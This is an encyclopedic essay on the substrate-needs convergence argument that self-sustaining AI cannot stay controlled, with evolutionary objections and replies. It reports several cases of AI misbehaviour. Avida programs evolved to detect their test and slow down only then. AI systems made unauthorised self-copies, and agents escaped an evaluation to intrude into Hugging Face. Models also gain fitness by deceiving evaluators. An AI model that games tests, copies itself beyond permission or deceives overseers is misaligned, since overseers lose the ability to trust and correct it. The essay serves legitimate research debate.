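# Substrate-needs convergence and evolutionary arguments that self-sustaining AI cannot be controlled for long

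## The argument, its origin and its vocabulary

Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that machinery able to keep itself going without people would eventually remake the Earth to suit its own physical needs and kill the people living there, whatever goals and safeguards its makers had built in. Such machinery would have to make its own replacement parts, which means running mines, chemical works, chip plants and power stations. Those processes need particular physical conditions, many of them deadly to humans. Parts whose side effects happen to create such conditions would last longer and multiply faster than other parts, so the conditions would spread across the planet over time. "Substrate" means the material something consists of, which is silicon and metal for the machines and carbon-based tissue for us.

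The claim comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer. He usually writes of "AGI/APS", short for artificial general intelligence and advanced planning systems. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), given the day the GPT-4 paper came out, he described advanced planning systems as software that helps a company or an army plan in a complicated world, possibly without being an agent itself. Landry agrees with optimists that general AI could do more or less anything physically possible, but denies that it would do so for human benefit. He thinks misalignment, a mismatch between what the AI does and what people need, is guaranteed, and he classes the technology as an ecological hazard that would permanently end all life on the planet.

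Landry writes in a format of his own, and the argument has reached people working on AI safety largely through others. Remmelt Ellen, who runs research programmes in the field, questioned Landry at length before being persuaded, and has published explanations of the argument since 2023. By Ellen's count, the effort produced seven summaries, each of which still had to be talked through with its readers. Roman Yen condensed Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, which argues that silicon machinery and carbon-based life need such different surroundings that they could share a planet only with a barrier between them. According to the dialogue, only the machines could maintain the barrier, and people would have nothing to offer them in return. The most orderly version is Will Petillo's sequence of five posts, *Substrate Needs Convergence*. Its first post, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which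 Ellen helped to edit, breaks the argument into nine steps. Petillo takes no position there on whether the argument is true, but admits to being less sceptical than before.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is almost as old as the theory of evolution. In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler sent a mock-solemn letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines formed a new kingdom beside the plants and animals, and that their usefulness to man shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. He expected machines to surpass humanity in time but to treat people gently, much as people treat their horses and dogs, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. This would last only until machines could reproduce without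 help, and Butler saw that people had an interest in developing that ability. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. The letter later became a chapter of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

By the time J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin (1991) discussed machine reproduction in *Artificial Life*, it had become an engineering problem. John von Neumann had shown in the late 1940s that a self-reproducing machine is possible in principle, and a NASA-sponsored study group had concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment on the Moon would be enough to start a colony of aluminium-mining machines able to copy themselves. Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years. They expected these organisms to evolve very fast because an intelligent machine, or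 its owner, could write an improvement straight into the design of the next generation, whereas an animal cannot pass on through its genes what it has learned. They wrote of space, which has no air or water, "Machines thrive where humans perish." They also warned that people who built self-reproducing weapons might later be unable to dismantle them.

That essay already contains much of the convergence argument, but not its conclusion. Farmer and Belin thought artificial life might be either the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation, and that those who built the first organisms could influence which. Landry holds that no design can secure the good outcome for long.

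### Control, general AI and safety

Ellen starts from definitions, because three of the terms in the argument have looser meanings elsewhere.

The first term is *control*. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen writes that one system controls another when it influences the other so as to bring about the states it desires, out of all possible states. In practice, Ellen takes this to require a loop of five operations, in which the controller senses its surroundings, models them, simulates how effects will spread, compares the results with reference values, and acts to correct any departure. A household thermostat senses, compares and acts, but it doesn't model or simulate. The controller can be a person or the machinery itself. An AI that sincerely aimed at human welfare would still have to detect how its actions affected people and correct whatever had gone wrong, and Ellen counts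 that as control too. Alignment, the project of building AI whose goals suit humans, then amounts to supplying the loop with good reference values.

*Lenses of Control*, the second post of Petillo's sequence, uses jet planes to illustrate how much such a loop has to cover. Engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but they have put far less effort into addressing the harms jets impose on everybody else or steering where the technology goes next. Some of those wider effects, such as military demand, have plausibly in turn influenced what engineers design. The convergence argument is about controlling these wider effects across the whole planet for as long as the machinery exists.

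Ellen uses *general AI* to mean self-sufficient learning machinery. It is self-sufficient if it can operate and maintain its parts, and therefore produce them, without further dealings with humans. It learns if it tracks outcomes in several domains and varies its own code, keeping what works. It is machinery if it consists of standardised, connected parts made from artificial materials, unlike bodies grown from DNA. The definition doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. A company or an economy that had automated its entire chain of production would qualify, but a highly intelligent model in a data centre that people build, power and repair would not. When GPT-4 was new, Ellen placed it in a gap between narrow and general AI. Petillo's posts use "AGI" in the more usual sense, for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the term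 can refer to rather different things in this literature.

Later wording in *Limits to Control* replaces "general AI" with "fully autonomous AI" and adds that the machinery must not need any other organic life either. Outside this group, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a closely related idea in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* They call it "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep their own population growing if every human died.

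Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because there may be no stable boundary around an individual computer or robot. Computers and robots can swap parts, add parts and copy code from one body to another, whereas a human being has a skin, a fixed brain and one set of memories. Ellen and Petillo therefore treat general AI as a changing population of *components*, meaning any pieces of code or hardware that the machinery can keep, copy, alter or replace. A component that differs from the version it came from is a *variant*.

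Petillo's third post, *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, contrasts this picture with two more familiar ones. Someone who imagines an AGI as a very clever robot may expect it to fly off into space and leave humanity alone. An AGI imagined as a puppet-master, commanding swarms of robots and factories, would have less reason to abandon the Earth's resources and would trust its own units to stay loyal. The psychohistorian comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a mathematician predicts the course of history and steers it with small nudges. Petillo likens the control system of a self-sufficient AGI to the psychohistorian, except that in the real world large numbers do not average out the chaos. The system's models would go wrong in major ways, and its nudges would have to work through the same machinery it was trying to steer.

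The remaining term, *stays safe*, is a minimal standard. Machinery stays safe in Ellen's sense if the conditions it causes around the planet remain within the range that humans need to survive. The definition does not cover freedom, prosperity or the wishes of the survivors. Ellen chose this minimum deliberately, because if people cannot have even this much, they cannot have anything more ambitious. How long safety must last is less settled. In theory, "long term" means forever, but for practical purposes Ellen has put it at decades to centuries in one place and over a thousand years in another, and *Limits to Control* gives hundreds of years.

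### Uncontainability and convergence

Ellen uses these definitions to separate two claims that readers easily confuse. Let *p(t)* be the chance that self-sufficient learning machinery, once it exists, has made the world lethal to all humans by time *t*.

*Uncontainability*, the weaker claim, means that nobody can soundly guarantee, by any method, that *p(t)* will stay below some acceptable ceiling over the long term. *Convergence* means that *p(t)* necessarily approaches 1 over time, as long as the machinery persists in some form.

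Convergence implies uncontainability for any ceiling short of certainty, but the reverse does not hold. A risk that nobody can bound may still be small, just as an old bridge that an inspector cannot certify may stand for centuries. Arguments for limits on the control of AI mostly support something like uncontainability, the weaker claim. Roman Yampolskiy (2022), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew on evidence from several fields to argue that full control of advanced AI is impossible, which falls well short of showing that extinction must follow. Ellen thinks uncontainability is already reason enough never to build general AI, on the precautionary principle that whoever introduces a dangerous technology should first show it to be safe. But Ellen and Landry also assert convergence, and that claim needs an evolutionary argument because a lack of guarantees does not by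 itself drive events toward any particular outcome.

### Selection without a plan

The push is supposed to come from natural selection, which requires neither genes nor foresight. It operates in any population that meets three conditions. The members must vary, or there is nothing to select. Copies must tend to resemble their originals, which biologists call inheritance, or each generation loses what the previous one gained. And some of the inherited differences must affect how long a type persists or how many copies it leaves, or the mix of types changes only by chance.

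Petillo's concept of variation includes more than random mutation. A cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory, but the machinery may also learn new code from its inputs, assemble its hardware slightly differently, or connect old parts in a new arrangement. Inheritance comes from copying code and building hardware to stored designs. Reproduction of a component means manufacturing or installing more of the same.

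A variant could become common with only a small advantage. Suppose one in a million copies of a maintenance program differs from the rest, and the difference happens to make the factories install 1 per cent more copies of it, relative to the ordinary version, in each round of replacement. If nothing removes the variant and its advantage lasts, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1.01 per round, and the two are equally common after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) rounds, or about 1,390. Most of the dispute is about whether such a variant would persist unchecked in real machinery.

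In this example, neither the program nor anyone else wants more copies of it. This distinguishes the argument from *instrumental convergence*, a much better-known idea in AI safety, which says that planners with different goals tend to seek the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose goal is to cure cancer both have reason to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off. To act on that reason, each must represent the future and recognize that computers would help. Substrate-needs convergence does not require this foresight. For example, a cooling system's exhaust might happen to dry the surrounding air, which slows corrosion in the racks that hold its control code. That code will tend to survive longer than code that leaves the air damp, even if no part of the machinery represents dry air as a goal. The components have many other effects, most of them far less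 conspicuous than a change in humidity, and the same selection across all these effects shifts the environment toward what the hardware needs.

Ellen contrasts optimisation inside the machinery for explicit goals with selection from outside for implicit needs. The two processes could work together, and in *Lenses of Control* Petillo presents the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence. Most people who worry about AI already accept that a system may come to value its own growth as a means to something else. Petillo adds that this implicit value will eventually override the explicit ones wherever they conflict.

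Selection on side effects could continue in an AI with good goals, and could act on the goals themselves. Building such an AI, however hard, would therefore remedy the danger from harmful plans, but perhaps not the danger from selection. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* counts *value drift*, a gradual and unintended change in the goals a system acts on, as an especially disruptive kind of variation, since goals that favour growth would tend to spread. Dan Hendrycks has made a separate evolutionary argument, based mainly on competition among AI systems and their developers.

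### The nine steps

Petillo frames the steps for artificial superintelligence, or ASI: an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself, and limited only by what intelligence can achieve in theory. The choice blocks an easy reply, that a cleverer machine would avoid the problem. In plainer words, the steps are these:

1. No system, however capable, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
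2. Machinery that changes itself, by repairing, upgrading or copying its parts, inevitably has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some newly learned or newly built parts will come to act in ways that favour growth more than the machinery intended.
4. Natural selection favours such parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. To hold the original goals in place against this constant pressure takes more control than any system of any kind can have.
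6. Over time, parts and goals that serve the parts' own needs with maximum efficiency replace, in growing proportion, those that do not.
7. The physical needs of silicon-based machines and carbon-based life are fundamentally incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The machinery therefore gives way in the end to the pressure to expand, and over the long term destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

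The conclusion goes further than Ellen's definition of safety requires. In step 9, all biological life disappears, including microbes, while convergence in Ellen's sense concerns only human survival. A much smaller change to the planet than the one Petillo describes could cause human extinction.

The argument does not depend on whether there is one AI or many, whether AI improves slowly or suddenly, or how much hierarchy its parts have. Even a *singleton*, a decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it, would be a population of components. This is why the argument at first seems strange to people who expect one well-designed AI to take charge of the world and who regard competition between AIs as the main evolutionary danger.

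Petillo laid the argument out in steps so that critics could say which one they reject. Someone who thinks that unintended effects will never produce parts that seek growth beyond what the original goals demand rejects step 3. Someone who expects living things to outcompete machines rejects step 8. Most of the disagreement is about step 5, which commenters on the post, including Ellen, identified as the crux. It is also the boldest step, because it claims that every possible system needs more control than is available. The earlier steps require only that control be imperfect, which hardly anybody disputes.

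Petillo describes ordinary alignment research as resting on four requirements. Developers must know how to instil goals reliably, and how to select goals that they would accept once the AI acted on them. The goals must also be acceptable to humanity as a whole. People must then use the safe systems, and reckless or malicious builders must not displace them with unsafe ones. Substrate-needs convergence adds a fifth requirement, that a system that is safe at first must remain safe at scale and over the long term. If the argument is right, there is no chance of meeting this requirement, and meeting the other four only delays the outcome.

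Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the outcome it describes is plausible, not that it is likely or certain. Each of these claims needs a very different kind of support, and plausibility can be argued for far more briefly. Petillo compares growth-oriented variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, and leaves open whether an ASI would police its parts better or worse than a body does, treating this as a question about likelihood. The paper's case for step 5 is likewise intuitive, not a proof. Landry and Ellen claim that the outcome is certain, but whether anyone has a proof of this is disputed.

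## When natural selection acts on machines

Steps 3, 4 and 6 make up the evolutionary part of the argument. In step 3, parts arise that favour growth more than intended. In step 4, selection favours these parts, and in step 6 they gradually replace the rest. All three steps concern changes in the make-up of a population, and the population geneticist George Price published an exact formula for such changes in 1970.

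### The Price equation

Take a population of components that differ in some measurable trait *z*, such as how much heat they give off. Each component leaves some number of copies in the next round of replacement, counting itself if it is still running. Divide that number by the population average and call the result *v*, the component's relative fitness. Its copies may not match it exactly, so let *d* be the amount by which their average *z* differs from its own. The average of *z* in the next round is then the average of *v* × (*z* + *d*) in this one. Because *v* averages 1, subtracting the old average of *z* leaves

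change in average *z* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v* × *d*)

E is the average over the population, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when components with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

The covariance is the selection term. E(*v* × *d*) is the transmission term, which covers everything that makes copies differ from their originals, including copying errors, learning and repair. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives a short form of the equation with only the selection term. He adds that it needs a correction when, for example, better food makes a whole generation taller without changing its genes. Machinery built to restore its parts to a stored design also has a transmission term.

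The equation holds for any population, so it can't be used to predict anything without values for the fitnesses and the changes that occur during copying. If parts that favour growth leave more copies, the selection term is positive, but the total may not be, because it also includes the changes during copying.

### What correction does to a rare variant

In the earlier example, a variant maintenance program with a 1 per cent advantage needed about 1,390 rounds to grow from one copy in a million to half the population. For most of that time the variant would be barely noticeable. It would make up one copy in 10,000 after about 460 rounds and one in 100 after about 930. By about 1,850 rounds it would make up 99 per cent.

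How long this takes depends on the length of a round. If the machinery reinstalled its software every hour, the variant would make up half the copies within two months. If the variant were a chip design and the machinery replaced its chips every five years, the same growth would take nearly 7,000 years. Even a chip with a 10 per cent advantage would need more than 700 years. Code can evolve within the periods that Ellen means by "long term", but hardware would need large advantages or quick replacement to do so.

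Now suppose that a checking routine compares new copies with a master version and resets a fraction *c* of the variant copies. Let *z* be 1 for a variant and 0 for an ordinary copy, so that the average of *z* is the variant's share of the population, *q*. If *s* is the variant's advantage, here 0.01, the two terms become

selection: *sq*(1 − *q*) / (1 + *sq*)

transmission: −*cq*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sq*)

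While the variant is rare, its share is multiplied by about (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) each round. It can spread only if *c* is smaller than *s*/(1 + *s*), which is just under 1 per cent when the advantage is 1 per cent.

| Variant copies reset in each round | Fate of a variant with a 1 per cent advantage |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches half the population after about 1,390 rounds, and later nearly all of it |
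| 0.5 per cent | Levels off at just under half |
| 0.9 per cent | Levels off at about 9 per cent |
| 2 per cent | Declines, halving about every 68 rounds |
| All | Disappears in one round |

New variants may keep arising. If one ordinary copy in a million turned into this variant in each round, a 2 per cent reset rate would hold the variants at about one copy in 10,000 indefinitely. Resetting every copy would leave only the current round's new errors. Because no error would outlast its round, errors could not build on one another or accumulate, even over a million rounds. Scrapping the variants instead of resetting them would have the same effect on their numbers, but it enters through the selection term, as lower fitness.

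Step 4 therefore describes the selection term correctly but does not determine the total. A modest amount of correction can cancel a modest advantage. But a variant that doubles its relative numbers in every round will spread unless the routine catches more than half of its copies. A variant that the routine misses has a *c* of zero, so it will outgrow an equally productive one that the routine catches. Machinery that learns also cannot reset everything to a fixed master copy, because it has to let some changes through. How faithfully it can preserve its goals while doing so is a separate question about error correction.

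Relative fitness poses a separate problem for the convergence argument. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a gene leads its carrier, Frodo, to save the species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because everybody else survives too. The cooling system described earlier gained from drying the air because the racks nearby held its own control code. Dry air around the whole planet would preserve every rack, including those running code that had done nothing about humidity, so the covariance would be zero. Selection among components can favour surroundings that specifically suit a component's own copies, but it does not directly favour planetary conditions that benefit all components equally.

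Natural selection does not prevent such pollution either. A component whose fumes harm every machine equally is at no disadvantage to its rivals, and fumes that harm only people do not affect its fitness once the machinery can do without people. If selection did make the Earth lethal, it would probably do so through the growth of whatever multiplied fastest, with the damage as a by-product.

### Copying fidelity and cumulative change

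Yudkowsky wrote his essay against Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue wherever competing actors had limited resources and passed on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought the prediction ignored quantities such as how accurately those characteristics are passed on. Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied. If descendants hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations earlier, the effects of any selection before then are lost. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread over 768 generations. Another gene that depends on it can then arise and spread, and evolution builds complex things by repeating this process.

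Most useful mutations are lost by chance while they are still rare. The probability that a single new one takes over is roughly twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance. By the same rule, a lone copy of the maintenance variant would have about a 2 per cent chance. It would be safe from being lost by chance only once there were hundreds of copies.

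Self-copying nanodevices could match the fidelity of DNA, but Yudkowsky took up a suggestion from the Foresight Institute for keeping them from evolving. Their makers would encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled the entire message. Assembly mistakes would not pass to later generations, because each device would build from a digital copy of the original instructions. Some assembly faults might still reproduce themselves, as misfolded prion proteins do in the brain. For example, a robot arm that lacks one carbon atom might build arms that lack it too. But a device with one atom fewer might copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. With so small an advantage, such devices would need well over a billion rounds of copying to grow from one in a million to half the population.

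He concluded that strong cumulative selection needs all of the following for many iterations: entities that replicate, substantial variation in their characteristics and in their reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over long stretches, and frequent replacement of much of the population. Self-sufficient machinery would have several of these, since its code copies digitally and its parts wear out and are steadily replaced. It differs from the encrypted nanodevice in variation, because by Ellen's definition it rewrites its own code and keeps what works. Encryption protects a design from accidental changes, but not from deliberate changes whose side effects the machinery has misjudged.

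A commenter under the essay pointed out that evolution can matter without building anything complex. Suppose engineers make nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit stops them, and one mutant's offspring lack a working circuit. A single step of selection would be enough for runaway replication. The convergence argument uses both single-step and cumulative selection. One variant that has lost a limit on its growth would satisfy step 4. Step 6 describes parts that serve their own needs at maximum efficiency, which would take a long accumulation of improvements, so it needs everything on Yudkowsky's list.

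### The argument from competition

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI appeared in March 2023 and relies on a different mechanism. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, when a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother becomes ready to mate again, which helps him spread his genes even though he has no concept of fitness.

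Hendrycks supports the first premise mainly by arguing that AIs meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects many AI agents rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. He thinks inheritance is easy to satisfy, since the Price equation requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He also expects some agents to spread more than others because people buy, copy or imitate them.

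Competition among the people who deploy the agents makes this dangerous. In Hendrycks's illustrative story, companies give their agents goals and side-constraints, and less scrupulous companies replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser constraint have more options and do better, so rivals copy the change. After months without a mistake, managers stop checking outputs, then hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Once AIs design their successors, a generation might last minutes, and the first designers' intentions would soon stop mattering. Hendrycks did not regard any of this as inevitable. He proposed careful design of the agents' motivations, constraints on their actions and institutions that reward cooperation, and he allowed that unprecedented global coordination could stop the selection altogether.

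Landry and Ellen apply selection to components, while Hendrycks applies it to whole agents and the firms behind them. The convergence argument does not depend on markets or arms races. In Hendrycks's account, people lose control to agents that deceive them and seek power, whereas in Landry and Ellen's, people die because their physical surroundings change. A world government that ended competition, or a single AI without rivals, would remove most of what worries Hendrycks but would leave a population of components for selection to act on. Hendrycks's argument can apply much sooner, though, because it does not require self-sustaining machinery.

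### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differential reproduction) but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet these conditions, yet breeders made them docile by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

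Boudry and Friederich replace the yes-or-no test with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is whether traits pass only from parent to offspring or also sideways between lineages, as when one company borrows another's technique. They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. In AI development, techniques often spread between lineages, designers make large changes at once, and people decide at every point which systems to release. In Hendrycks's own example of web browsers, Internet Explorer died out because users were tired of a slow and insecure program, which is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

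Competition between breeders can make a product safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines that neglected safety lost customers and paid large settlements. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They acknowledge that AI has more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, and that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since a military can breed a weapon just as some people breed fighting dogs. They expect selfish and dominant systems if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources over many generations.

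Boudry and Friederich disagree with Landry even about self-sufficient machinery, which is feral by definition, because they think that a highly intelligent AI would breed itself. It would plan which features to develop and which to discard, and they ask why a superintelligence would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". In effect, they deny step 5. But a breeder can select only on what it can detect. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Any effect that the machinery fails to notice remains under blind selection, however carefully it breeds for everything else. Better foresight leaves fewer such effects, but whether it can make the rest harmless is a question about control that evolutionary theory alone can't answer.

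In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, questioned the comparison with dogs. The paper draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, but it argues that control could fail even in breeder scenarios. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from the biologists' side by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected for traits that left them in charge of the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets humans keep control. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.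 The point about *c* in the example above applies here to a whole population.

The HUN-REN Centre researchers also come close to Landry's conclusion, with a shorter argument. They argue that an efficient self-replicating system shares resources with humanity and would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, which implies that they think complete control is possible for now.

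Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. The example shows that skill at a task need not bring a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents that can write and run code, since a chess program cannot affect its own reproduction. Müller and colleagues had also objected that when models are copied freely, there is no central breeder, and many users, some malicious, do the selecting. Boudry answers that crops and dogs never had a central breeder either, since thousands of people bred them in many directions, and that harm from a system bred for a malicious purpose comes from the person who bred it.

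Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, by accident or malice, and to be very hard to eradicate, but not to end the world. He notes that computer viruses and their hunters have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The parasite comparison offers little comfort about self-sufficient machinery, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, while such machinery needs nothing from people. Early humans, who drove several species of large animal to extinction, are a closer precedent. Boudry mentions them in a footnote as an exception, but thinks feral AIs would be different because they would face well-behaved AIs on the human side. That reply holds only if the well-behaved AIs stay that way, which the convergence argument disputes.

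### Experiments in digital worlds

Researchers have watched blind selection act on computer programs for more than thirty years. The ecologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra around 1990 to let programs evolve without anybody choosing the winners. The programs shared one block of memory and used a simple language of 32 instructions. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, worked out its length, claimed free memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra flipped bits at random, both in stored programs and during copying. When the memory filled, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, usually the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved closer to deletion.

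Parasitic programs of 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the copying procedure and used a neighbour's instead. Because short programs take less time to copy, the parasites multiplied fast until hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites, capturing their processor time and using it to copy themselves. In some runs, complete self-copying programs shrank to 22 instructions, just over a quarter of the ancestor's length.

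Tierra demonstrates steps 3 and 4 very clearly. Ray did not set parasitism as a goal, and no program represented it as one. It spread because it helped programs replicate. The programs also shrank, which resembles the efficiency in step 6. Boudry treats Tierra as a real case of blind evolution with selfish replicators, deception and arms races, though one confined to a sandbox.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolving programs that surprised them, includes an episode that is relevant to correction. It took place in Avida, a later system of the same type, in which organisms that perform certain computing tasks get to run their code faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates without their also evolving to replicate faster. So he had the system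 pause at each mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed flat for a time and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them, stop replicating during the test and speed up afterwards. He changed the test to use random inputs like those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still replicate faster outside. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and removing any organism that was outcompeting its ancestors.

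The outcome gives some support to both sides. Each imperfect filter selected for whatever it failed to catch, as the antibiotic comparison predicts, even though the organisms had almost no intelligence. But the filter that directly measured the quantity Ofria wanted to limit, in the environment where it mattered, worked. He could build it because he cared about a single number and his software recorded everything. A controller trying to keep a planet habitable would need comparable measurements of air, water, soil and heat, and of the effects of components it had not yet built.

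These experiments cannot show how fast selection would act on real machinery, or whether it would overcome serious correction. Their designers deliberately introduced mutations and gave the programs no master copy to return to. The physical computers kept copying their own system software faithfully through millions of generations of evolving programs, so every run of Tierra is also a small demonstration of reset working. The programs also had no bodies and competed for memory and processor time in a world with fixed physics, so neither Tierra nor Avida tests whether machines would alter their surroundings to suit the materials they are made of.

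### Whether present AI lineages evolve

AI systems probably do undergo natural selection in the minimal sense. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) observe that model lineages replicate when companies deploy them or distil them (train a new model on an old one's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Their formal model covers the period when such lineages depend on human support. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), defines a generation as one cycle of improving a model or agent, and treats selection among the variants that exist at the time as the counterpart of natural selection. It separately treats the case in which agents themselves decide where to search for improvements.

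But people still do nearly all the selecting. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 as a step toward open-ended evolution. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests the result and keeps promising versions as possible parents. The agents improve their own ability to write code this way. However, Boudry points out that humans chose the programming problems used as tests, and success on them largely decides which agents have offspring. He calls this breeding, and the evidence supports that description.

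Replication without people is closer. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which models broke into host computers and made unauthorised copies there. They present these findings only as an opening to the ecosystem scenario, not as a result of evolution. Lo and Zhao describe an incident from a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had escaped the limits of their test, which matters a good deal for security, but this should not be taken as a result of evolution either. For evolution to follow, agents would also have to differ in heritable ways that affected how many copies each one left, and keep doing so over many rounds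 of copying.

There is no agreed measure of how near that is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but think regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model, for its capacity to evolve.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry still sees no evolutionary stake in how current models behave. He argues that a gene has interests because its future numbers depend on its effects, whereas a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he said that deception reduces a model's fitness because laboratories retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. If being caught reduces a lineage's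 prospects, then deceiving without being caught protects them, so deception does affect propagation, though through human judgement.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this danger for AIs that design their own successors. It replaces the random mutations of biology with a branching tree of possible designs, in which earlier AIs direct the search. Fitness in this model does not have to rise over time, and the population concentrates on the fittest design it can reach only under extra assumptions, including that fitness has an upper limit. This result counts against any claim that selection must drive self-designing machinery toward maximum growth, and so against reading step 6 as a general law. However, Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, evolution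 selects for both deception and ability. Designing the next generation intelligently therefore changes which variants selection acts on, but does not remove selection as Boudry and Friederich hope.

All this assumes that the AI is the thing that evolves. But Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing mutual dependence could turn people and AI into one integrated unit. Selection would then act on that unit as a whole, somewhat as it acts on a body rather than on each of its cells. The idea is speculative, and its test is demanding. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, such composites would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation as composites. If they did, a variant that harmed its human part would lower its own fitness,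 and selection would work in people's favour for as long as the machine part could not reproduce alone.

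## Selection among the parts of a single system

An AI without rivals cannot be outcompeted, so it might seem exempt from natural selection. If it is, the convergence argument applies only to a world of competing machines.

### The singleton objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a society of uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy themselves almost instantly. Uploads that never rested, or that handed most of their thinking over to standard modules, might outcompete those that still enjoyed music, friendship and games. In the worst case, nobody conscious would remain. Bostrom did not predict this, but he asked what people could do if evolution tended that way.

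One way to control this selection is to stop harmful variants from arising. Encryption and error-correcting codes might nearly eliminate random copying errors, but new variants would also come from recombined modules, added abilities and ordinary learning. Preventing all of those might require denying everyone the freedom to change. Bostrom preferred to alter which types prosper, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising the minds worth keeping. He argued that only a singleton could do this for long. A country that taxed its most productive inhabitants would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would reappear among countries. A singleton could sustain the inefficiency because it has no competitors.

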